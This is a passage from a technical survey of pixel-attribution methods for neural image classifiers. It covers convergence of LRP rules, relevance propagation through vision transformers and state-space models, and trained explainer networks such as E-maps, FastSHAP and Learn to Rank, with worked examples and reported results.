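The methods in the last row of the left-hand column fail for a different reason, which is that they remove negative or small values during the backward pass. The alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly, but its maps were noisy. The proof covers the positive-only rule, while the evidence for PatternAttribution is mainly experimental.

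As a result, a map may not depend on the class it is supposed to explain. For an image containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule applied to VGG-16 produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Randomizing the last layers' weights also barely changed the maps of the converging methods, although the network could no longer classify images.

DeepLIFT avoids the problem by letting positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues altered it to keep the two separate, it converged too. This supports their explanation, because they removed only the feature they thought prevented convergence.

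They suggest that the defect went unnoticed partly because most images in the usual test sets show a single object, and a map that outlines this object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. Arras and colleagues had found that the positive-only rule highlighted the right objects in a network that answers questions about rendered scenes, and suggested that convergence might matter only in extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf later disputed this after training a similar network and comparing 1,000 maps. The maps changed when they changed the question, but not when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer. This network combines the question with the image features midway through, so a map can depend on the question without depending on the later layers that choose the answer.

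*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as pictures of the input information that the network used, not as scores for the pixels. That could explain why these methods have helped to find classifiers that rely on misleading cues. But such a picture does not divide the classifier's score among the pixels, which is what LRP was designed to do.

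### Different rules at different depths

LRP's supporters mainly respond by using different rules in different parts of the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use the basic rule in the final, fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. The basic rule can pass on differences between classes before the alpha-beta rule averages them away. They found that the resulting maps do change with the class.

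Sixt and colleagues tested this combination and found that it solves only part of the problem. In VGG-16, randomizing the weights in the last layers changed the maps, but mostly by making some regions stronger and others weaker. The fine detail stayed the same. Sixt and Landgraf explain that if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the layers above it can adjust the map only on an 8 × 8 grid, so they cannot change which edges or textures stand out within a square.

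In ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem even at this coarse scale. The network averages each feature over the whole image just before its final layer, so the basic rule can work in only one layer. Below that, the convolutions cover a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few convolutions are enough to mix relevance across the entire image.

Subtracting the maps of other classes from the map of the class being explained also makes the result more specific to that class. Sixt and colleagues object that this doesn't fix the underlying problem, because the maps still come from the same converging calculation.

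*Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes that relevance takes through a network, as well as the totals that arrive at the pixels. Replacing trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, changed the routes for the alpha-beta rule from the first replaced layer onwards, but the maps kept some of their structure. The later layers affect how relevance travels, but much of that effect is lost when the contributions of all the routes are added up at each pixel.

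## Backward passes through vision transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through layers that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which compute some of their weights from the image. In these networks, the method's basic rules can count evidence twice or lose it, and researchers have proposed several fixes since 2022.

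### Patches, attention and normalisation

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is 16 × 16 pixels, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. The network multiplies the pixel values in each patch by learned weights to produce a list of numbers called a token.

The tokens then exchange information through attention. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them weighted sums of its numbers. The network compares token j's query with the key of every token i to get a match mⱼᵢ. Softmax, the function that also converts class scores into probabilities, turns the matches into attention weights Aⱼᵢ that add up to 1. The output for token j is the average of the values under these weights:

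oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢvᵢ

After attention, a small ordinary network processes each token separately. Both steps start with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Both also add their output to their input, so information can bypass them. After many such layers, the network computes the class scores from the average of the tokens or from an extra "class token" that doesn't correspond to any patch.

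### Double counting and cancellation

Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. Suppose a patch has an attention weight of a = 0.8 and a value of b = 5, so it adds a·b = 4 to the output. The derivative is 5 with respect to a and 0.8 with respect to b, so gradient times input assigns 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the weight and 5 × 0.8 = 4 to the value. The total is 8, although the patch contributed only 4. The backward pass carries both shares to the pixels, so the map counts the same evidence twice.

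The softmax causes a different problem, because its outputs are not proportional to its inputs. Two matches of zero give weights of ½ each, but a rule that divides the weights in proportion to the matches is undefined here because the matches sum to zero. Adding 10 to both matches leaves the weights at ½.

Layer normalisation cancels relevance. If we double all of a token's numbers, their standard deviation doubles too and the output stays the same. By the argument that made gradient times input complete for ReLU networks without bias terms, the shares must now add up to zero. For example, the layer turns (3, 2, 1) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the score is the first of these outputs, the shares are:

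| Input | Gradient times input | With the standard deviation held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 2.45 |
| 2 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.22 |

(The shares in the middle column add up to zero before rounding.)

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove that attention generally breaks conservation of relevance and that layer normalisation always does. Layer normalisation adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and it passes on only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance it receives. In a transformer that classified MNIST digits from irregular patches, the sums of the gradient-times-input maps were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

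### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights, and layer normalisation becomes a subtraction and a multiplication by a constant. In the example above, the whole 4 goes to the value and none to the attention weight. A programmer only has to mark these quantities as constants and run gradient times input as usual.

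Freezing a vision transformer's attention weights in the backward pass is similar to freezing the switches in a ReLU network, which leaves the gradient unchanged. But attention weights change with almost any change in the image, so freezing them removes part of the gradient.

Ali and colleagues tested the repair on text, molecules and MNIST digits, but not on photographs. The sums of the maps came close to the scores, and they attributed the small gaps to bias terms. In one test, they started from an empty input, added its parts from most to least relevant and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. On sentences from film reviews, this average was 0.847 for gradient times input and 0.908 for the repaired method. Freezing only the normalisation gave 0.907 and freezing only the attention weights gave 0.855, so nearly all of the gain came from freezing the normalisation.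 On MNIST the improvement was much smaller, from 0.942 to 0.948.

The frozen map leaves out how the attention weights were determined. Suppose a token attends to two patches with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 5 and 0. The output is 4, and the first patch receives all the relevance. If the second patch had matched the query as well as the first, both weights would have been 0.5 and the output would have been 2.5. The second patch's content therefore affected the output, but the patch receives no relevance. The token that produced the query also receives none for its effect on the weights.

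### Passing relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, try to include this missing part. AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. It then passes the weights' relevance back through the softmax to the matches, and finally splits each match's relevance equally between query and key. The softmax rule comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual input. If Aᵢ are the attention weights and Rᵢ their relevances, match i receives

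mᵢ · (Rᵢ − Aᵢ Σₖ Rₖ)

In the two-patch example, the first value and its attention weight each receive a relevance of 2. If the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 come from matches of 1.39 and 0, the first match receives 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 2) = 0.55 and the second receives 0. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 1.45 to a hidden bias term. They argue that the softmax should have one because it produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

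The rule inherits a weakness of gradient times input. If both matches were higher by 1, the attention weights would be the same, but the matches would receive relevances of 0.95 and −0.40. The competing patch would now get negative relevance because of an offset that doesn't affect the output.

Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors also makes the map depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The three factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). This violates implementation invariance, which requires the same attributions for calculations that always give the same result.

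You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with frozen attention on BERT, a language model, using film reviews. They removed one input at a time and measured how much the output changed. Frozen attention agreed better with these changes, especially when applied in the middle and later layers, even though removing a word lets the attention weights change. They attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on derivatives and so poorly predicts the effect of a change as large as a removal. On this account, where the model attends does matter, but AttnLRP estimates its effect badly.

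AttnLRP, which was designed for both language models and vision transformers, has done well in removal tests on images. Its maps were visibly noisier for vision transformers, for which Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule. This rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance, so that positive contributions count for more. *Playing the Network Backward* compared methods on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, by removing the top-ranked 20% of pixels step by step from 565 photographs. Removing important pixels should lower the score, so a lower average is better. The average was 6.43 for AttnLRP, 7.02 for SmoothGrad and 8.08 for the plain gradient.

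### Finer detail than a patch

Some methods for transformers use only the attention weights and produce one value per patch. Enlarging these 196 values to cover the image's 50,176 pixels gives blurred maps or a checkerboard. Relevance propagation can continue from the tokens to the pixels, because the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels in each patch. But every patch goes through the same weights, which can imprint a repeating grid on the map.

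Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, try to remove the grid while keeping the detail. They write each layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is the table of weights that the layer applies to the input X, and B is a constant. The product rule splits the derivative into two parts. One is L(X), and the other describes how L(X) changes with the input. DAVE discards the second part, as Ali and colleagues do for attention and normalisation, and does the same for smooth activation functions such as GELU.

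DAVE then computes the weights for 50 copies of the image, each slightly rotated and with a little noise added. It rotates the weights back, averages them and multiplies the average by the original image. Evidence from the object turns with the object, so rotating the weights back lines it up again. The grid stays fixed to the frame of the image, so rotating the weights back misaligns its copies, and they largely average out.

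The tests used four vision transformers of the same size but with different training. The first measure below is how often the map's highest value lay on the object, and the second is how much of the map lay inside a box around the object. Chefer-LRP, an earlier method, combines relevance with attention gradients and works at patch resolution.

| Model | Highest value on object: DAVE | AttnLRP | Chefer-LRP | Share inside box: DAVE | AttnLRP | Chefer-LRP |
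|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.2% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 78.6% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| DeiT-B | 63.5% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 82.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-III-B | 65.8% | 53.8% | 52.3% | 82.4% | 77.7% | 81.9% |
| DINO-B | 51.3% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 83.4% | 76.0% | 81.6% |

DAVE scores only slightly better than the coarse method on the second measure, and it scores worse on ViT-B. A box around an object is much larger than a patch, so fine detail adds little to the score on this measure.

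Without averaging, DAVE's map would sum to the score minus the contributions of the bias terms, but averaging breaks this equality, as it does in SmoothGrad. Whether the grid is an artefact is also debatable, because the network does process the image in patches. A map that hides this describes how the network treats a neighbourhood of similar images. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a small set of pixels that preserves the output. This avoids the backward division, but the resulting mask does not show how much each pixel contributes.

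### Merged patches and shifted windows

Newer transformers often change the grid as they go. Swin, for instance, computes attention only within small windows of tokens, shifts the windows between layers, and at certain points merges each block of 2 × 2 tokens into one. AttnLRP has no rules for these operations. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, propose to cover such networks by sorting every operation into one of four types:

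- **Weighted sums**, including the merging of patches, use the gamma rule.
- **Products of two image-dependent quantities** use frozen attention, so relevance goes only to the value.
- **Normalisations and gates** keep their divisor or gate constant.
- **Rearrangements**, such as shifting windows, move each token's relevance back to where the token came from.

If each operation conserves relevance, so does any sequence of them. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attached rules to individual operations before HiLRP did, propagating relevance along the graph of operations that deep-learning software records.

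Patch merging illustrates the effect of the gamma rule. Suppose four tokens with positive values contribute 3, 1, −2 and 0 to a merged token with a relevance of 2. The basic rule gives each token a relevance equal to its contribution. The positive-only rule, from which Nishankar and colleagues start, gives 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The gamma rule with their setting of γ = 0.25 gives 2.5, 0.83, −1.33 and 0. Under each rule, the shares add up to 2.

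HiLRP also guards against vanishing relevance. If one normalisation layer lacks the relevance rule and is differentiated in the ordinary way, the relevance below it can sum to zero without any error message. This happened easily because a widely used software library defines several variants of the layer, and changing the main version does not change them all. HiLRP therefore checks every normalisation layer first and stops if one lacks the rule.

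The next table compares HiLRP with AttnLRP, applied without rules for the additional layers, on 100 photographs per model. A sum of 1 means the map adds up to the score. The pointing score is the fraction of images in which the map's highest value lies on the object.

| Model | AttnLRP: sum | AttnLRP: pointing | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
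| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

Maps that added up to zero, or to three times the score, still had their highest values on the object in most images, so someone who only looked at the maps would not have noticed the fault.

However, HiLRP's own maps are far from complete. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the score never reaches the pixels. Nishankar and colleagues state that conservation is exact only between tokens, and they attribute the loss to the gamma rule in the first layer and in convolutions. On EfficientViT-B2, the sum over pixels also depends strongly on γ, which the theory does not determine.

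HiLRP uses frozen attention instead of AttnLRP's softmax rule because frozen attention kept 0.82 of the relevance in a comparison where the softmax rule kept 0.29. The choice has a drawback on the ordinary ViT-B, where HiLRP's pointing score was 0.70 and AttnLRP's was 0.78. For regions of 50 images, HiLRP's rank correlation with approximate Shapley values was 0.53 on Swin-T and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients, reached 0.52 on Swin-T but only 0.08 on EfficientViT-B2.

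### Backward rules as a game

The two-player game in *Playing the Network Backward* covers both gradients and the alpha-beta rule. In the gradient version, the players start at the score and move back towards the pixels. The game stops if it reaches a unit that is off. At a unit that is on, it continues to one of the unit's inputs, chosen at random with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Each move also multiplies the stakes by the sum of the absolute values of the unit's incoming weights.

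The two-pixel network shows how this produces a gradient for the image (2, 1). The weights into the score are 2 and 1, so the stakes triple and the game moves to the first hidden unit with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3. Each hidden unit then doubles the stakes and leads to either pixel with probability ½. The game reaches the first pixel with expected stakes of 2 + 1 = 3, always on the first player's turn. It reaches the second pixel with expected stakes of 2 on the first player's turn and 1 on the opponent's, because that pixel's weight to the second hidden unit is negative. Subtracting the opponent's stakes from the first player's gives (3, 1), which is the template.

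In a second version of the game, the players choose the route themselves, with a penalty for being too predictable. A setting called temperature controls the strength of the penalty. At the standard temperature of 1, the players choose inputs in proportion to their contributions, which gives the alpha-beta rule. At the first hidden unit, where the pixels contribute 2 and 1, the players choose them 67% and 33% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 80% and 20% at 0.5. For attention, the players have to follow the network's actual attention weights, so this game also doesn't explain why the network attends where it does. Relevance is conserved except for what bias terms and stabilising constants absorb.

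The best version on ViT-B/16 used a temperature of 0.4 and avoided tokens whose matches were sensitive to noise. Its localisation score, which is higher when the map lies on the object, was 0.711, against 0.644 for both AttnLRP and the gamma rule. The standard setting scored 0.509, so the gain came from the adjustments rather than the alpha-beta rule itself. Similar adjustments raised the best result from 0.613 to 0.685 on VGG-16 and from 0.711 to 0.719 on ResNet-50, two convolutional networks.

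In the removal test where AttnLRP scored 6.43, the sharpened version scored 7.48. Its maps fitted the object better but were worse at finding the pixels that the classifier's score depended on. A network may rely on an object's surroundings, and sharpening can remove that evidence from the map.

### Products in state-space models

VMamba, a state-space model, replaces attention with a memory. It reads the patches in sequence along four routes across the image and updates a state h at each step t:

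hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + τₜBₜuₜ

Here uₜ is the content of the current patch, τₜ and Bₜ determine how much of it enters the state, and Āₜ determines how much of the old state remains. All of these depend on the image, so VMamba has the same problem with products as a transformer, including a product of three factors.

An earlier method, MambaLRP, freezes the factors that control the memory. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, instead give every factor a share, by comparing the image with a reference as DeepLIFT does. If a product ab changes from a⁰b⁰ in the reference, with Δa and Δb the changes in its factors, the shares are

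Rₐ = b⁰Δa + ½ΔaΔb

R_b = a⁰Δb + ½ΔaΔb

These are the Shapley values of the product. In the earlier attention example, with a reference in which both patches have a weight of ½ and a value of 0, the rule gives 0.75 to the attention weight and 3.25 to the value, which add up to 4. The rule credits the weight only for exceeding ½. For three factors, the rule also gives each one a third of the part that requires all three to change. With a reference of zero, 2 × 3 × 4 therefore gives 8 to each factor, regardless of the order of multiplication. MambaLIFT also treats layer normalisation as a product, so it does not need to freeze the standard deviation.

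On VMamba-T, the smaller of two models tested on ImageNet photographs, the sum of MambaLIFT's map typically differed from its target by about one part in ten million, compared with 31% for MambaLRP. The targets differ, though, because MambaLRP has to account for the whole score, including bias terms, which cancel when MambaLIFT subtracts the reference's score.

Kakati and Puhan then removed pixels from 1,000 other photographs, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two score curves. On VMamba-T, the gap was 4.16 for MambaLIFT, 3.88 for MambaLRP and 2.54 for integrated gradients with the same references as MambaLIFT. On the larger VMamba-B, it was 3.81 for MambaLIFT and 3.72 for MambaLRP. When they blurred pixels instead of replacing them with the average colour, MambaLIFT and MambaLRP were nearly equal on both models. MambaLIFT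 was much slower, taking 8.7 seconds per image when it processed one reference at a time, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP.

The maps changed with the choice of reference, even though they summed almost exactly to the score difference being explained. That difference averaged 8.93 with a black reference and 8.94 with a reference of the average colour, but the rank correlation between the two sets of maps was only 0.11.

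MambaLIFT assigns relevance to the part of the network that selects what to remember, which is roughly what frozen attention leaves out. To check the relevance shares, Kakati and Puhan reset individual mechanisms to their reference values and recorded the change in the score. The correlation between relevance and this change was −0.09 for the selection mechanism and 0.29 for the content entering the memory. The mechanisms interact, so a mechanism's share of the score does not predict how the score changes when that mechanism is reset.

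## Training a second network to produce the map

Vision transformers and state-space models each needed new backward rules. Another approach is to train a second network to divide the score among the pixels. This network learns from thousands of images to output maps that meet some condition, and can then produce the map for a new image in one forward pass. The map's meaning depends on that condition, which differs greatly between methods.

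### The equivalency map

Sengupta and Anastasio train a network to compute T in the equation f(x) = Σᵢ Tᵢ(x). They split an existing classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a final layer, which turns the features into a score. They keep the encoder's weights fixed and replace the final layer with a decoder, which turns the features into an image of the original size, called the equivalency map, or E-map. A last layer, with every weight fixed at one, adds up the map's pixels.

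Training adjusts only the decoder. It minimises the squared difference between the original classifier's score and the sum of the map, averaged over the training images:

[f(x) − Σᵢ Tᵢ(x)]²

The method uses no reference image and sets nothing aside for bias terms, so the whole score has to end up on some pixel.

The encoder halves the width and height of its feature images at each max-pooling layer. The decoder has one block for each of these layers, and each block doubles the size again in three steps:

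1. A transposed convolution spreads each value over a patch of 2 × 2 positions.
2. A skip connection brings in the encoder's own features of the same size, which still contain fine detail.
3. Several convolutions with 5 × 5 filters, each followed by ReLU, combine the two.

One more convolution and a ReLU then reduce the block's 128 feature images to a single image, the E-map.

Sengupta and Anastasio tested the method on three medical tasks. The simulated mammograms (128 × 128 pixels) consist of artificial tissue texture, and the abnormal ones contain a soft round tumour in one of nine positions. Some of the retinal scans (256 × 256 pixels) show drusen, deposits beneath the retina. Some of the chest X-rays (1024 × 1024 pixels) show cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. For each task, they built E-map networks from a small classifier with four convolutional layers and from VGG16.

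| Task | Small classifier | Its E-map network | VGG16 | Its E-map network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mammograms | 77.8% | 77.8% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Retinal scans | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.33% | 83.0% | 81.2% | 81.0% |

Two networks with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes, so comparing their scores is a better test of whether one imitates the other. The paper reports errors between 0.0003 and 0.003. If these are mean squared errors, like the training loss, the largest corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.05 between scores. The E-map network also copied weaker classifiers. With a single convolutional layer, the small classifier's accuracy on mammograms fell to 70%, and its E-map network's accuracy fell to the same level.

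Accuracy on the chest X-rays rose as the decoder got deeper, from 61% with no 5 × 5 convolutions in the decoder block to 64.2% with two, 79.3% with three and 83.0% with five, then levelled off at 83.1% with seven. Each extra layer lets a map value depend on a wider neighbourhood, which may explain the improvement. Having a classifier to imitate also helped, since the network reached only 73.2% when Sengupta and Anastasio trained all of it directly on the disease labels.

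In abnormal images, the bright parts of the E-maps tended to lie on the abnormality. To measure this, Sengupta and Anastasio took the top 1% of pixels in each map of a chest X-ray, about 10,000 pixels, and calculated how many fell inside the region that radiologists had marked. The averages cover 100 test images:

| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| E-map | 89% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% |
| LRP | 83% |
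| Guided backpropagation | 71% |
| Gradient (saliency map) | 30% |
| Grad-CAM | 12% |

The heart fills a large part of a chest X-ray, so a map can score well here without being precise. Overlap with an abnormality also does not show that a map is faithful to the classifier, which may have relied on something else. The comparison is uneven too, because the other five methods explain the original classifier, while the E-map belongs to its replacement.

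### What the squared error leaves open

The training loss depends only on the sum of the map, so adding an image whose pixels sum to zero doesn't change the loss. Requiring one decoder to work for all images doesn't remove this freedom. In the two-pixel network, the encoder is the hidden layer and the score is 2h₁ + h₂. Decoders that output (2h₁, h₂), (h₂, 2h₁) or (2h₁ + h₂, 0) all have zero loss on every possible image, so more training images would not help to choose between them. For the image (2, 1), their maps are (4, 1), (1, 4) and (5, 0).

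The ReLU at the end of the decoder removes some of this freedom by ruling out negative values. If a score is close to zero, every pixel of the map must then be close to zero too. This is probably why the E-maps of normal images showed no particular pattern, and why the E-maps of tumours that the classifier missed did not mark the tumour. When the score is high, however, the decoder can still distribute it over the pixels in any way.

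The ReLU also conflicts with the paper's description of negative pixels as lowering the score and favouring a "normal" decision, because a map produced by a ReLU has no negative pixels. Its sum cannot be negative either, so it could not match a logit, which is usually negative for normal images. Kurtzweil (2024), in *New AI model draws treasure maps to diagnose disease*, a university news article, describes the output as a number between 0 and 1 with a cut-off of 0.5. If so, the E-map divides up a probability, which its sum can match despite the ReLU. But evidence against the disease can then appear only as smaller positive values elsewhere in the map.

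Another drawback of dividing a probability is that more evidence adds almost nothing to the total once the probability is near 1. Doubling the logit from 5 to 10 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995. This may have affected an experiment in which every abnormal mammogram contained two tumours, one always in the centre and the other in a varying position. The E-maps mostly marked the central one. Sengupta and Anastasio attribute this to the fixed tumour being easier for the model to exploit. That may be true of the original classifier, but the decoder could have produced the same maps even if the classifier had used both tumours, because the two always appeared together and the decoder could match the score by responding to either. Erasing one tumour at a time and recording the original classifier's score would distinguish between these explanations.

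The paper examines one useless solution, in which the decoder copies the encoder's features into the map and fills the rest with zeros. Sengupta and Anastasio first trained a decoder to produce these padded maps. When they started ordinary E-map training from that decoder's weights, the maps stayed close to the padded form. When they added random noise to the starting weights, the padded solution disappeared once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.1. They conclude that training from the usual random weights is unlikely to produce it.

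This is reassuring about that solution, but it also confirms that the loss does not determine the map, because different starting weights led to different maps with the same loss and images.

Stability was tested by training decoders from three random starts, each with a different distribution of initial weights, and comparing their maps by structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. The similarity was 0.98 for the mammograms and retinal scans. For the chest X-rays, one pair of starts gave 0.98 and another gave 0.85. Ordinary training therefore tends to find much the same map each time. But the decoders all had the same design and could share a bias, so their agreement does not show that the original classifier determines the map. Two maps can also score high simply because both are dark over most of the image.

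The maps are most likely localised because of the network's design. A 5 × 5 convolution moves information by only two positions in each direction. The small classifier has four convolutional layers and one pooling layer, so with filters of ordinary size, each value in its E-map depends on a neighbourhood perhaps a few dozen pixels wide. The decoder therefore has to build the score of a whole X-ray from local contributions, rather than compute it in one place and write it in a corner. The easiest way to do this is to respond where the image looks abnormal. This constraint is much weaker with VGG16, which halves the resolution five times. A single 5 × 5 filter in the first decoder block spans 80 pixels of the original image, so a few such layers can carry information a long way.

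Sengupta and Anastasio say that their method replaces the original classifier with another of similar accuracy rather than interpreting it. They also say that no theory guarantees that an E-map will mark the features the classifier uses, although they have not seen it fail to do so. If a hospital used the new network, each decision would be computed from the E-map, but only the final addition would be transparent, because a deep network produces each value in the map. The E-map is weaker evidence about the original classifier, because the two networks agree on ordinary scans but may respond differently to a scan with part of it covered.

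### Learning Shapley values

Other methods use a loss that also constrains the sums over parts of the map. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to predict Shapley values, the average effect of adding each pixel or region. At each training step, a program picks an image and a random set S of its regions, and obtains the class score v(S) with only those regions visible. The explainer's loss is

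[v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} Tᵢ(x)]²

where v(∅) is the score with nothing visible. The values of the visible regions therefore have to account for the change in score that those regions cause together. A separate condition requires the whole map to add up to v(all) − v(∅).

In the two-pixel network, adding only the first pixel to a black image raises the score by 4, and adding only the second leaves it unchanged. The table shows the two losses for several maps of the image (2, 1). The Shapley loss is averaged over the two single-pixel sets.

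| Map | E-map loss | Shapley loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (4, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 0 | 4.25 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 12.5 |

All five maps have the lowest possible E-map loss. The Shapley loss is lowest for (4.5, 0.5), the exact Shapley values. Even there it is above zero, because the two pixels interact and no fixed pair of numbers fits every subset.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, prove that this loss has exactly one best map for each image. They also show how it limits the explainer's error. If L is the explainer's average loss and L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, then the average distance between its maps and the exact ones is at most

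√(2H(L − L*)), with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)

for n regions. With two pixels, H is 1. The even split (2.5, 2.5) exceeds the minimum loss by 4, so the limit is √8, or 2.83, which is also its actual distance from (4.5, 0.5). With 196 regions, H is about 5.9. The limit cannot serve as an error bar in practice, because L* is unknown without the exact values. But it does mean that a badly trained explainer is wrong about something well defined. An E-map decoder has no such target, beyond the sum.

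The explainer's target depends on how the classifier handles missing regions. By default, FastSHAP trains a surrogate network to reproduce the classifier's output from partly hidden images. With a perfect surrogate, the explainer would learn conditional Shapley values. Covert and colleagues' ViT Shapley makes the transformer's attention skip hidden patches and fine-tunes the transformer on randomly masked images. Without fine-tuning, the transformer's predictions were reasonable when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but they got worse as more were hidden.

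Both methods give one value per region on a 14 × 14 grid, so their maps are much coarser than E-maps. ViT Shapley makes its maps complete by adding an equal share of any shortfall to every region. FastSHAP's image experiments did not do this, so their maps need not add up to the score difference.

The main benefit is speed. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes after about two and a half hours of training. KernelSHAP with the same kind of surrogate took 586 minutes. Covert and colleagues found that one pass of ViT Shapley was as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 classifier evaluations per image.

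ViT Shapley also did well when Covert and colleagues removed patches from most to least important, a test in which a lower probability for the correct class is better. On Imagenette, that probability averaged 0.691 during removal, against 0.779 for a form of LRP and 0.951 for a random order. On X-rays of bones and joints, it averaged 0.307, against 0.537 for the plain gradient, the next best method. The test used the same fine-tuned classifier that had supplied ViT Shapley's training targets, which probably helped, but the method also scored best when a separately trained network classified the masked images.

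A trained explainer that does well on average can still produce a poor map for some images. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) warn that trained explainers can produce inaccurate and misleading maps. Their method detects doubtful cases and uses more computation on them. The user chooses what fraction of images receives the extra computation.

### Learning the order of the pixels

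Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer directly on two removal tests. The deletion test replaces the image's pixels with those of a reference image, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the class probability as it goes. The insertion test adds the original pixels to the reference image in the same order and takes the same average. A good ranking gives a low deletion average and a high insertion average, so the loss is the deletion average minus the insertion average.

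Training needs a gradient, but a ranking changes abruptly when two values swap places. Schinagl and colleagues therefore use a soft sort, which assigns each region partly to several neighbouring ranks. Adding up each region's assignments to the top k ranks gives a mask with values between 0 and 1. The program uses this mask to blend the image with the reference, passes the result through the classifier and backpropagates the gradient to the explainer.

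If the explainer ranked single pixels during training, it might learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses of the classifier, as adversarial noise does. The explainer is therefore trained to rank the squares of a grid that changes position and varies in size from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 squares. An additional penalty discourages isolated peaks. The trained explainer still outputs a value for every pixel.

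These maps do not divide the score among the pixels. For the two-pixel network, (6, 1), (5, 0) and (4.5, 0.5) all rank the first pixel above the second, so they get identical results in both tests, although only the last two add up to the score of 5. The soft sort is somewhat sensitive to the gaps between values, but the loss does not require the values to add up to the score.

On ImageNet photographs and ViT-B/16, the explainer was nearly as good as or better than a much slower method, TIS, which removes sets of tokens. Three further training steps on the individual test image improved it again:

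| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Rank | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 s |
| Learn to Rank, three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 s |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 s |

An explainer trained on the deletion and insertion tests should do well on them. Schinagl and colleagues report gains on other measures too, but acknowledge that the two tests are imperfect proxies that depend on the reference image. Each new classifier also needs a newly trained explainer.

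The maps follow object outlines closely, which Schinagl and colleagues present as an advantage over patch-level methods. Some of that sharpness may come from the explainer's encoder, DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network that they kept frozen. DINOv3 can supply good object outlines regardless of which pixels the classifier uses.

### Encoding the answer in the explanation

A trained explainer takes the whole image as input, so it can compute the answer first and then encode it in the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a simple example from text classification, in which an explainer selects a full stop when the answer is positive and a comma when it is negative. A second network can then predict the answer perfectly from the punctuation mark, although the mark is not evidence for it.

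In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that L2X can encode an image's class in the positions of the pixels it selects. The method trains two networks together: a selector that chooses a few pixels and a predictor that names the class from those pixels alone. The selector can use different positions for different classes, and the predictor learns which positions go with which class. On MNIST digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with one pixel per image.

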